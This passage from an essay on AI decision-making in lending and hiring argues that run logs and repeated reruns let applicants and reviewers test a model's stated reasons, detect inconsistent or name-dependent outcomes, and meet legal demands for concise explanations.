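The case for records is strongest when a decision relies on wrong facts. In the loan example, the entry for step 1 points to the wrong person's file, and the applicant can check this without trusting the model's own explanation.

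Repeated tests can reveal that a model's decision varies from run to run, which no single explanation would show. *Thought Branches* used eight résumés on which the model had given inconsistent recommendations, and on average it recommended an interview in 46 per cent of runs. Someone rejected by such a system could receive a sensible paragraph about being overqualified, even though another run might have recommended an interview. Her best argument for a review would be the results of other runs on her résumé.

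The applicant would need many runs to show that her name had mattered. If the model accepted her in 40 of 100 runs and accepted the same résumé under another name in 50 of 100, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With the same rates over 400 runs of each version, it would arise by chance less than one time in 200. The employer would also have to keep the exact model, prompt and settings, which is difficult if a vendor updates or withdraws the model.

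The main objection to relying on records is that a log shows what happened but not why it was acceptable. It may show that the agent read the right file and then refused the loan, but not which rule justified the refusal. It may also run to thousands of lines, too long to meet the Court of Justice's requirement in CK's case for a concise explanation.

The organisation can answer this objection by giving reasons in its own name, whether or not a model drafted them. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debt, she or a reviewer can test that claim. They can look up the recorded debt in the log, lower it in a copy of the application and rerun the model. If the refusal rate stays the same, the bank has to find another reason or reconsider its decision.
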